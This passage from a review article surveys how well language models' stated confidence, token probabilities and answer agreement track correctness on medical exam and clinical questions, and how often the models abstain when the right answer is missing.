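Even the best Brier score in the study, 0.157 for o1-preview, was poor. The model answered 81.6% of the questions correctly, and it would have had a better score, 0.150, if it had stated 81.6% confidence on every question. A doctor would therefore have learned no more from its ratings on individual questions than from its average accuracy. The same was true of GPT-4o, which scored 0.208 but would have scored 0.192 by stating its average accuracy every time.

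Some features of the study's design probably made the models look worse. Of the 300 questions, 138 came with images that the models never saw. The researchers also think that prompting the model to imitate an expert may have encouraged overconfidence. A limit on output length cut off some replies before the confidence score, mainly those from reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

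Comparing the two studies gives a rough test of how much the format matters. GPT-4o got 74% of the questions right in both. Its mean confidence was 63% when it divided 100% among the options, and 89% when it rated its answer from 0 to 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also got 74% right in both, and its mean confidence was 70% in the first format and 86% in the second. Both models were therefore underconfident in the first format and overconfident in the second. The questions differed too, but that seems unlikely to explain GPT-4o's 26-point difference in confidence at the same accuracy. Discrimination was about equally weak in both formats.

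Confident errors were common in *Performance of the Large Language Models*, which used 237 questions from China's nurse licensing examination and counted a confidence score of 8 or more as high. GPT-4o gave a high score to 67 of its 71 wrong answers, and Gemini 2.0 Pro to 30 of its 32. These confident errors made up 28% of all GPT-4o's answers and 13% of Gemini's. Gemini's share was lower because it made fewer errors overall, as both models gave high scores to about 94% of their wrong answers.

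### Six later models in 20 specialties

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, drew 100 questions from each of 20 specialties in MedMCQA, a large collection of multiple-choice questions at medical-school level. Six models answered all 2,000 questions and, in a second step, rated their confidence in their answers. The ECE values below are averages over the specialties. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, shows the ECE each model would have had if it had always stated 100% confidence.

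| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE if always 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 0.089 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 | 0.154 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 0.143 |

These calibration errors are much lower than those of the 2024 models on gastroenterology questions, where only o1-preview got down to 0.100. But much of the improvement comes from higher accuracy. Gemini 2.5's ECE was about what it would have been if the model had stated 100% confidence in every answer. Boie and colleagues infer from the GPT-5 family that larger models are better at assessing themselves, but the larger models also answered more questions correctly, which lowers ECE by itself. GPT-5-nano, the smallest of the three, had the ECE furthest below what constant 100% confidence would have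 given it. The study measures only ECE and accuracy, which can't show whether a model was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

Each specialty has only 100 questions, and on a test of that size even a perfectly calibrated model can get an ECE of about 0.05 by chance. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 are therefore weak evidence that either model is miscalibrated, and the difference of 0.003 between them is too small to justify ranking one above the other.

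The specialties differed more than the models did. Mean ECE ran from 0.041 for skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Some of this spread is chance. If a model's true accuracy were 90% in every specialty, its measured accuracy would have a standard deviation of 3 points across specialties, and its best and worst of 20 would typically be about 11 points apart. Gemini 2.5's accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, barely more than chance would produce. GPT-4o's was 6.5 points, which suggests real differences. Averaging over six models removes less of this noise than it would if each model had answered different questions. The researchers also acknowledge that difficulty is a confounder. Social and preventive medicine had the lowest accuracy, so its high ECE could equally be due to hard questions or to something about the specialty.

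The prompt was also confusingly worded. It told the model to rate "the uncertainty of the proposed answer" from 0, "definitely uncertain", to 100, "definitely certain". A model that is highly confident in its answer but follows the word "uncertainty" might reply with 5, which the researchers would record as 5% confidence. This can't have happened often, because a reversed rating on a right answer contributes a gap of about 0.9, so an ECE of 0.060 allows reversals in at most 7% of replies. But reversals in just 2% would account for almost a third of that ECE. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) uses a nearly identical template with "confidence" in place of "uncertainty", and running both on the same answers would show whether the wording matters.

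The template also calls the answer "proposed" and appears to put it in the researcher's message. If the effect that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found in open-weight models extends to these six models, this would have lowered their stated confidence. A user who asks a chatbot how sure it is of what it just wrote might then see more overconfidence than the table shows.

ECE doesn't generally show how often a model is confidently wrong, so confident errors have to be counted directly. Boie and colleagues also write that an ECE of 0.10 means confidently wrong recommendations in at least one decision in ten, but a model that always states 90% confidence and is always right has that ECE and makes no errors. A model that always states 60% and is right half the time also has an ECE of 0.10, and none of its errors are made at high confidence. The inference does hold for a model that always states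 100% and is right 90% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 may have been close to that. Both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 were wrong in fewer than 10% of their answers, so their rates of confident errors were also below 10%.

### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found the same pattern in 11 models, including o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Overall, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, but none of the six question sets is medical.

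That average combines underconfidence and overconfidence. On reading questions from the SAT, a US college entrance test, o3 was right 98% of the time, but its stated confidence was 76%. On logic puzzles from the LSAT, the law school entrance test, GPT-4o was right 36% of the time with a stated confidence of 86%, and Claude Sonnet 4 was right 45% of the time with a stated confidence of 71%. The same puzzles were easy for o3, which solved 97% of them with a stated confidence of 82%, so the direction of the error depends on how difficult the questions are for the particular model.

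Michael and colleagues favour the explanation that confidence is only a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes too little as questions get easier or harder. Unless confidence is too high at every level of difficulty, it will therefore be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. This explanation doesn't require any special bias.

Comparing a reading test with logic puzzles changes the subject as well as the difficulty. To vary difficulty alone, the researchers built LifeEval. The model learns a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables give the real probability. For a person of sex $s$ who has reached age $a$, a guess of $k$ is within $r$ years with probability

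$$p(k, r \mid a, s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\, q_i(s).$$

Here $S_i(a,s)$ is the chance that this person lives to age $i$, and $q_i(s)$ is the chance that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. This lets the researchers compare each stated confidence with a known probability, whereas most tests only show whether an answer is right or wrong.

For guesses that had to be within one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, and the real probability was 9.6%. For guesses that had to be within 20 years, their average stated confidence was 80.5%, and the real probability was 92.0%. On a straight line through these two points, stated confidence rises by 0.56 percentage points for each percentage point of real probability. The line shows overconfidence when the real probability is below about 66% and underconfidence when it is above.

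Reasoning models were much better calibrated than chat models on LifeEval. Their average ECE was 0.037, against 0.150 for the chat models, and their stated confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the real probability, against 0.48. Some of this advantage may come from memory. An automated check found strong signs that the model was using actual life-table values in about 71% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. The hard-easy effect remained in the replies without any such signs.

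Part of the underconfidence on easy tests may also come from the format. The science and reading questions on which most models were underconfident asked them to divide their probability among the options. Omar and colleagues used the same format, and five of the 12 models they tested were no more confident than they were accurate. The format cannot explain all of the underconfidence, because models give a single number on LifeEval and were still underconfident at 20 years.

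*The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* (Ghosh and Panday, 2026) makes the related claim that weaker models are more overconfident, much as unskilled people are said to be. Its main example is Kimi K2, which had 95.7% confidence and 23.3% accuracy. The data look faulty. On one set of four-option sentence completions, Kimi K2 was right 6.6% of the time, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The paper also reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had a mean confidence of 86 with a standard deviation of 41, which is impossible for scores between 0 and 100. Separately, when two models are equally confident, the less accurate one always looks more overconfident.

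### Harder cases and newer models

The hard-easy effect predicts that a model with a small calibration error on textbook questions will be much more overconfident on cases that it often gets wrong. Han, Shin and colleagues, in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (2026), tested three of the models from the MedMCQA study (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o) on such cases, along with Gemini 3 Pro. The models saw the images and a short history for 94 cases from a Korean ultrasound society, chose one of five diagnoses and stated a confidence in the same reply. The median share of the society's subscribers who got a case right was 59%. These are the results for the first replies of the three newer models:

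| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.0% | 0.176 | 0.719 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.9% | 0.340 | 0.706 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.5% | 0.208 | 0.532 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest ECE of the six models on MedMCQA. On the ultrasound cases, its ECE was more than five times as high as on MedMCQA, and GPT-5's was almost three times as high. If all of the error was overconfidence, Claude's mean confidence fell by 12 points, from about 95% on MedMCQA to about 83% on the ultrasound cases, while its accuracy fell by 40 points. The images and the different prompt may have contributed to the increase in ECE, and 94 cases is a small sample (the 95% interval for Claude's ECE is 0.244 to 0.439). Even so, the increase is in the direction the hard-easy effect predicts and is too large to be due to chance.

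Discrimination seems to have improved. GPT-4o had an AUROC of 0.597 on these cases, almost the same as in gastroenterology, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were above 0.7. The older finding that stated confidence barely separates right from wrong medical answers therefore probably no longer holds for those two models. It still applied to Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest accuracy but an AUROC close to chance.

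Overconfidence on medical questions has persisted since the models of 2024. In November 2026, *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* found two open-weight models strongly overconfident on medical multiple-choice questions. Adjusting a single parameter removed most of the calibration error, but having the models answer only when confident substantially helped only the most accurate one. The newest proprietary model in any of these medical tests is Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025. Models change quickly, so the figures above should not be read as estimates for the leading models of late 2026.

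There is reason to expect the problem to be worse in practice than in these tests, because medical questions often don't show how hard they are. In LifeEval the difficulty is clear from the question, since guessing an age at death to within one year is harder than to within 20. But a question about adjusting the dose of an obscure drug for poor kidney function reads just like the same question about a common drug, and a model that has only partly learned the obscure drug's dosing may not detect the difference. The gastroenterology results fit this explanation. Naderi and colleagues graded their questions by how many human test-takers got them right, and in the six models they examined closely, confidence stayed almost level as accuracy fell.

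The other reason is that doctors choose what to ask. An examination covers a specialty's ordinary cases and always lists the right answer among the options. A specialist who consults a model only about puzzling cases asks it much harder questions than any examination does, so the model's examination results overstate how well calibrated it is on those cases. A hospital that wants to know how far to trust a model's "90%" would need to test it on the cases its doctors bring to it.

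## Token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers

Researchers can estimate a model's confidence from its token probabilities, or from how often its repeated answers agree, instead of asking it how sure it is. On medical exam questions, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence did, at least in models from 2024 and earlier. Token probabilities are harder to use on free text and on answers that follow long reasoning, so running the question several times is often more practical in those cases.

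### Reading a probability from an option letter

At each step, a language model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose the dosing question from the first section has four options and the model has to reply with a letter. At the letter's position, it computes the logits below. All other tokens, such as "The" or a line break, together add 64.4 to the sum.

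| Token | Logit | $e^{z}$ | Probability over all tokens | Probability over the four letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (250 mg) | 2 | 7.4 | 0.011 | 0.013 |
| B (500 mg) | 6 | 403.4 | 0.627 | 0.696 |
| C (750 mg) | 3 | 20.1 | 0.031 | 0.035 |
| D (1,000 mg) | 5 | 148.4 | 0.231 | 0.256 |
| All others | | 64.4 | 0.100 | |

For the last column, the researcher renormalises the probabilities by ignoring everything except the four letters and dividing each letter's probability by the four letters' total, 0.9. The model's confidence in B is 63% without renormalisation and 70% with it, and papers differ on which figure they use.

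Users can also change the temperature, a number that divides every logit before the softmax. A temperature of 2 would lower B from 0.696 to 0.509 in the last column without changing the order of the options. High temperatures make repeated answers more varied, and at a temperature of 0 the model in theory always picks the most probable token. Researchers also use temperature to correct miscalibration, by choosing the value at which confidence best fits a set of scored answers.

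The probability has to come from the point in the reply where the model states its answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues note that chat models tend to open with words such as "Certainly" or "Sure". When a model does this, the probability of "B" as its first token indicates little about the answer it goes on to give.

### Token probability and stated confidence in nine models

In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) compared token probabilities with stated confidence on 2,522 US medical licensing questions. They tested nine models, all from 2024 or earlier. Each model had to fill in a fixed template with only a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, so it gave no reasoning before the letter. The researchers used the letter's probability without renormalising it.

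Accuracy ranged from 56.5% for Phi-3-Mini to 89% for GPT-4o. Every model's typical stated confidence was between 90 and 100. The last two columns of this table show how often each model was right when its token probability was above or below the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers.

| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | Accuracy above threshold | Accuracy below threshold |
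|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 98% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 94% | 57% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 | 84% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.56 | 0.76 | 85% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 | 0.74 | 78% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.73 | 78% | 45% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 82% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.70 | 73% | 45% |

The difference matters in practice. The reported rates imply that someone checking only GPT-4o's answers below the token-probability threshold would have reviewed 28% of them and found 87% of the errors. With the best threshold for stated confidence, the same person would have reviewed 38% and found 74%. (Both figures are slightly flattering, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same questions.)

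The probabilities are still much too high to take at face value. The best thresholds lay between 91% and 100%, and for four models, including GPT-4o, they rounded to 100%. For those models, much of the useful information is in small differences, such as between 99.6% and 99.99%.

This overconfidence worsened the Brier scores. GPT-4o scored 0.09 with token probability and 0.10 with stated confidence. It would also have scored about 0.10 by stating 89% on every question, so even its good discrimination improved the score only slightly. The worst scores were 0.35 for token probability (Gemma 2 9B) and 0.42 for stated confidence (Phi-3-Mini). Both are worse than the 0.25 from always stating 50%, and Phi-3-Mini's 0.42 is close to the 0.435 it would have scored by always stating 100%.

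Token probability gave every model a better Brier score than stated confidence did. Bentegeac and colleagues interpret this as better calibration, but the Brier score also rewards discrimination. They measured calibration separately with a variant of expected calibration error (ECE) that adapts its bins to the data. Token probability almost always had the lower error, though stated confidence sometimes did better in the larger models. For a large model, token probability is therefore the better guide to which answers to check, but stated confidence may be closer to the actual success rate.

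The ranking of the two signals held on exam questions from India, mainland China, Taiwan and France, and changing the prompt made little difference. Token probability was a weak signal where a small model probably knew little. On the mainland Chinese questions, its AUROC was 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers suspect that these models were trained on too little Chinese text.

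They also tried perplexity, which combines the probabilities of all the tokens in the reply. It did worse than the probability of the answer letter alone in every model (0.77 against 0.84 for Llama 3.1 70B), probably because most of the reply was fixed wording from the template.

### Why a letter's probability is not a patient's risk

The text of an exam question is supposed to determine the answer. But a doctor often wants to know the pre-test probability, which is the chance that a patient has a disease, estimated before the test results arrive. This depends on how common the disease is among similar patients.

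Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, tested whether token probabilities can supply this number. They turned the records of 660 hospital patients into text that listed age, blood pressure, laboratory values and so on. Then they asked Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama 3 70B, from 2023 and 2024, whether each patient had sepsis, an arrhythmia or congestive heart failure. The options were "A. Yes" and "B. No", and the estimated risk was

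$$p(\text{yes}) = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A} + e^{z_B}}.$$

AUROC here is the chance that a random patient with the disease gets a higher probability than a random patient without it. It averaged 0.499 for token probabilities, no better than guessing, and was 0.509 for stated percentages. The token probabilities for all patients fell between 0.323 and 0.337.

Mistral's low ECE for sepsis mostly reflects how common sepsis was in this hospital group. Its ECE was 0.07 for sepsis, 0.18 for arrhythmia and 0.21 for heart failure. These conditions affected 43%, 16% and 11% of the patients, so a model that gave every patient a 33% risk of each condition would have ECEs of about 0.10, 0.17 and 0.22.

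A conventional classifier trained on the same patients' data did better on all three conditions. Gao and colleagues argue that estimating risk requires knowledge of real patient data and disease prevalence, which language models often lack. Training on text teaches a model how likely the token "A" is to come next, but that probability need not match the share of similar patients who have sepsis. The test was hard for these older models because they had to judge a list of laboratory values without reasoning first. It does not show how well current models estimate risk.

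### What instruction training does to token probabilities

GPT-4's (2023) token probabilities were well calibrated before instruction training and clearly worse calibrated after it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 on six open-weight models, using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They also separated the effect of the training from that of the chat format that usually accompanies it. This format marks the prompt as a user's message and the reply as an assistant's.

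| Model | Accuracy, base model | Accuracy, trained, chat format | ECE, base model | ECE, trained, plain prompt | ECE, trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
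| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, the training raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.131, and the chat format added another 0.027. Higher accuracy normally lowers an overconfident model's ECE, so the harm to calibration is probably greater than the table shows. Gemma 3 4B ended with an ECE about equal to its 42% error rate, as it would if it assigned nearly 100% probability to every letter it picked.

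The damage isn't limited to option letters. The researchers also showed each model an answer, asked whether it was correct, and read the probability of the token "true". This signal, P(True), works for an answer of any length because it needs the probability of only one token. Its ECE rose in all six models, from 0.027 to 0.113 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.021 to 0.655 in Gemma 3 4B. (Part of this rise may come from models' higher confidence in their own answers.)

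Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite two explanations from earlier work. The reward models that score replies during training may give higher scores to confident replies, whether or not they are correct. Training on human preferences may also concentrate probability on one preferred answer and leave little for the alternatives, including correct ones.

They measured ECE and Brier scores but not discrimination. The instruction-trained models that Bentegeac and colleagues tested still had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.87, so instruction training seems to distort the level of token probabilities more than their order. If so, rescaling the probabilities should correct much of the miscalibration. That fits the November 2026 results on medical questions in Arabic and English, where adjusting one parameter removed most of the calibration error.

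### Free text and semantic entropy

When a question has no answer options, a model can express the same dose as "500 mg", "500 milligrams daily" or "half a gram". If each wording has a probability of 0.2, the dose has a total probability of 0.6, but no single wording looks likely. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes this as mixing uncertainty about meaning with uncertainty about phrasing.

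Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure uncertainty over meanings instead. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group them by meaning. A second model checks whether two answers each imply the other. A new answer joins an existing group if both implications hold, and otherwise starts a new group.
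3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, which is zero when all the answers fall into one group and grows as they spread out.

In the version that *HalluScan* (2026) uses, a group's probability $p_k$ is simply its share of the answers, and the entropy over $M$ groups is

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{M} p_k \ln p_k.$$

The ten runs in the first section split six, three and one over three doses, so their semantic entropy is

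$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.90.$$

The maximum for ten answers is $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, so the normalised score is 0.39. If all ten answers were worded differently and counted separately, the score would be 1, and the model would appear maximally uncertain about the dose.

Semantic entropy depends on how the answers are grouped. A strict check, which requires two answers to imply each other, puts "500 mg" and "500 mg with food" in separate groups even though the dose is the same. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) argues that semantic entropy is also unreliable on its own, because small changes to a model can considerably shift the probabilities of its answers.

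According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, semantic entropy consistently detected errors better than token-level measures on general questions and longer texts. Bentegeac and colleagues still consider it impractical in a clinic because each question must be run many times. Farquhar and colleagues also designed it to catch only "confabulations", their term for arbitrary errors, which are likely to change from run to run.

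### Repeating medical questions

Doctors mostly ask open questions, and agreement between repeated answers has usually done better on these than stated confidence or token probabilities. In tests from 2024, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B answered patient cases in free text, and physicians graded the answers. The agreement measures compared 15 answers from the same model to each case. For GPT-4, the best agreement measure had an AUROC of 0.79 on diagnosis and 0.71 on treatment. Stated confidence and token probabilities were generally worse, although stated confidence did best for Llama 3 on diagnosis.

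Calibration depended on how agreement was measured. One measure converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists. It separated correct from incorrect answers well, but nearly all its scores were between 0.8 and 1.0, so they would need rescaling before being read as probabilities. Having GPT-4 count matching answers separated correct from incorrect answers slightly less well but gave much better calibration. Most signals also did worse on treatment than on diagnosis. A case may have several partly correct treatments but only one "best" answer in the key. In such cases, varied answers are a weaker sign of error.

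Agreement has a particular advantage for reasoning models. Many current ones don't show users token probabilities at all. Even where the probabilities are available, they cover only part of the model's uncertainty. The probability of an answer $a$ to a question $x$ is really an average over all the lines of reasoning $r$ that the model might have written:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)$$

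The token probability of the letter gives only the last factor, for the one $r$ that the model happened to write. In the dosing example, that factor was 0.99 because the reasoning had already settled the dose, but agreement between repeated runs was only 60%. Repeated runs also sample the reasoning, so their agreement estimates the whole sum. The estimate is rough. If the true value is 60%, the estimate has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points with 10 runs and 11 with 20.

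Han and colleagues ran each of their 94 ultrasound cases 20 times. This table compares three signals by AUROC. The third signal is the share of runs that chose an answer multiplied by those runs' mean stated confidence. If 12 of 20 runs chose an answer with a mean confidence of 80%, the signal is 48%.

| Model | First stated confidence | Agreement | Agreement × stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
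| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.532 | 0.790 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5 | 0.719 | 0.740 | 0.767 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.706 | 0.668 | 0.676 |
| GPT-4o | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.629 |

Agreement helped most with Gemini 3 Pro. For the other three models, the differences are small relative to the uncertainty from 94 cases, and Claude's single stated confidence was at least as good as agreement across 20 runs. Han and colleagues favour the combined score, partly because it cut ECE by more than 40% for both GPT-5 (to 0.098) and Claude (to 0.192). Some of this gain arises because the score multiplies two numbers below 1, which lowers confidence on every question. This helps on cases that models often get wrong but could produce underconfidence on easy ones.

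### When every run makes the same mistake

More runs give a better estimate of how often a model produces an answer, but that frequency can be far from the chance that the answer is right. If the model has firmly learned the wrong dose in training, nearly all of a hundred runs will return it. On the ultrasound cases, GPT-4o's answers were almost as consistent across runs as Gemini 3 Pro's, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.77 to 0.79 compared with 0.79 to 0.80 (1 is perfect agreement). But GPT-4o's majority answer was right in only 47% of cases, compared with 72% for Gemini.

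The clearest examples come from law and from much older models. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, asked four models about randomly chosen US federal court cases, with questions such as whether a case was real, who wrote the opinion and whether the court affirmed or reversed. Three of the models did not expose their token probabilities, so the researchers estimated confidence from agreement between repeated answers. They took one answer at temperature 0 and ten more at temperature 1, and counted how many of the ten matched the first. They then rescaled the confidence estimates to see how much this reduced the calibration error.

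| Model | Wrong answers | ECE | ECE after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 58% | 0.190 | 0.033 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69% | 0.099 | 0.051 |
| PaLM 2 | 72% | 0.057 | 0.049 |
| Llama 2 | 88% | 0.421 | 0.035 |

All four models were overconfident. GPT-4 made the fewest errors but was less well calibrated than GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, so its errors were more likely to recur when a user repeated the question. Rescaling made Llama 2's calibration look excellent, but only by lowering all of its confidences below 30%. Such low confidences fit a model that is usually wrong, but they don't help users find its few right answers.

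Agreement between repeated answers can fail completely as a sign of correctness, as it did when models were asked whether a case was real. All the cases in the main test were real. When the prompt included three worked examples, Llama 2 consistently denied that any of the cases existed, which gave it an ECE above 0.99. GPT-3.5, asked without examples, had an ECE of 0.008 on Supreme Court cases because it almost always answered "yes", which was always correct in that test. When Dahl and colleagues invented Supreme Court cases, it accepted 66% of them as real.

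These figures describe models from 2023, but later models also repeat wrong answers. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* measured agreement between repeated answers from o1, DeepSeek-R1 and other models on clinical problems designed to expose rigid reasoning. Confidence based on this agreement was too high even for the best models, and smaller models were more overconfident.

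## Recognising that the right answer is missing or unknown

If a model gives the same wrong dose in every run, a doctor can't detect the error by comparing its answers. The model could still avoid harm by declining to answer. A simple test of whether a model can detect gaps in its knowledge is whether it declines more often on questions it would otherwise get wrong than on those it would get right.

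Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 dosing questions right when it has to answer all of them. When allowed to decline, it declines 10 of the 20 it would get wrong (50%) and 8 of the 80 it would get right (10%). The first rate is higher, so the model has some ability to detect its own errors. A model that declined half of all questions at random would avoid just as many errors on average, but its two rates would be about equal.

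Measuring these rates takes care because a model that declines a question gives no answer to grade. Researchers can ask every question twice, with and without the option to decline. They can also write questions on which any definite answer is wrong, usually by deleting a crucial fact or the right option.

### "I don't know", "none of these" and "insufficient information"

The dosing example had four options (250, 500, 750 and 1,000 mg), and the right dose was 500 mg. A model could have good reason to choose none of them in three different situations:

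- It never learned how to adjust this drug for poor kidney function. The honest reply is "I don't know".
- The list leaves out 500 mg. The right reply is "none of these", and a model that knows the dose can give it with 99% confidence.
- The question leaves out the patient's kidney function. The right reply is "insufficient information", even from a model with perfect knowledge of the drug.

A model needs knowledge to choose "none of these", because it has to rule out every listed option. Most studies offer only one of these three replies and count every use of it as abstention, so their results depend partly on whether that reply's wording fits the situation.

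### Questions with missing facts

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of abstention. It tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on questions from 20 data sets, including more than 35,000 that have no definite answer. Some of these rest on false premises or concern things nobody knows. Others lack a necessary fact, as when the owner of a dog on 5 mg/kg of prednisone asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Any reply that withheld a direct answer counted as abstention, including one that expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem.

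The models abstained on nearly all the unanswerable questions in one set about things nobody knows, but on almost none of those in MediQ, a medical set. Model size made almost no difference among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. Training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematical and scientific questions. However, two pairs of models are weak evidence for a general claim, and varying o1's reasoning effort gave mixed results. A follow-up, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reports that reasoning models do recognise internally that a problem has no solution.

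Some of this failure comes from the instructions. When Kirichenko and colleagues added a system prompt that described when to abstain, both reasoning and standard models abstained more, without many more needless abstentions. They doubt that a prompt can fix what they see as an underlying inability to reason about uncertainty, but the improvement shows that the rates measured without the prompt understate what the models could do.

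In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) studied medical exam questions with missing facts. They had GPT-4.1-mini identify and remove the fact whose absence would most hinder a correct answer, then added an option to abstain. On AMBOSS, a private set of clinical questions, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 never abstained, even though removing the facts lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 74.4% to 59.6%.

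There are two reasons for some caution about that rate of exactly zero. The prompt told the models that only one option was correct and asked for their "best effort" at selecting it, which discourages abstention. The data may also contain a mistake, because in one setting GPT-4o's accuracy and both measures of its uncertainty are identical to four decimal places with and without the deleted facts.

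A small check by human annotators gives clearer evidence. They judged that a clinician would decline to answer 38 of 49 questions from which a fact had been deleted. A model from the Qwen family abstained on 5 of those 38 and on 2 of the other 11. Machcha and colleagues conclude that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily, because 5 of its 7 abstentions (71%) were justified. But abstaining at random would have been justified 78% of the time, so these figures are no evidence that the model could identify the unanswerable questions.

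### Medical questions without the right option

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, ran two experiments on 500 questions from MedMCQA, the collection that Boie and colleagues used. In the first, they added warnings to the prompt. The strongest told the model that the information might not be enough for a fully certain diagnosis and that it should answer cautiously if uncertain. Mean stated confidence fell by only 1.1 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the model.

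The researchers interpret this as a failure to respond to uncertainty, but the warnings didn't change the questions, and accuracy stayed about the same. With no warning, GPT-5 stated 81% confidence on average and got 83% right, so its average confidence didn't need to fall. The warnings also had more effect than the averages show. Under the strongest one, the share of GPT-4o-mini's answers that were wrong but given with more than 80% confidence fell from 24.8% to 16.2%.

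In the second experiment, the researchers replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". They counted that choice as a correct abstention and everything else as an error. This table shows confident errors, meaning wrong picks made with more than 80% confidence, as a share of all 500 questions.

| Model | Abstained | Confident errors | Mean confidence, right option listed | Mean confidence, right option removed |
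|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 42.8% | 90.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 42.4% | 90.1% | 87.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8% | 76.0% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 18.6% | 80.9% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.6% | 82.8% | 90.8% | 97.0% |

A model that picked one of the four options at random would abstain 25% of the time. Three of the five models abstained less often than that. GPT-5 was one of them, but fewer than one in four of its wrong picks had confidence above 80%, compared with about seven in ten for GPT-4o. GPT-5's mean confidence also fell by 12 points when the right option was removed, so its stated confidence partly reflected the missing answer even when its choice of option did not. A doctor who saw only the chosen options would have rated GPT-5 below GPT-4o, but one who ignored every answer with confidence of 80% or less would have seen far fewer errors from GPT-5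 than from GPT-4o.

The Llama figures are inconsistent. The paper defines abstentions and wrong picks so that they add up to 100%, but the rates it reports for Llama, 15.6% and 79.8%, add up to 95.4%. The rate of confident errors, 82.8%, is also higher than the rate of all wrong picks, which should include them. Replies that contained no valid option would explain both problems if only the confident-error rate counted them as errors.

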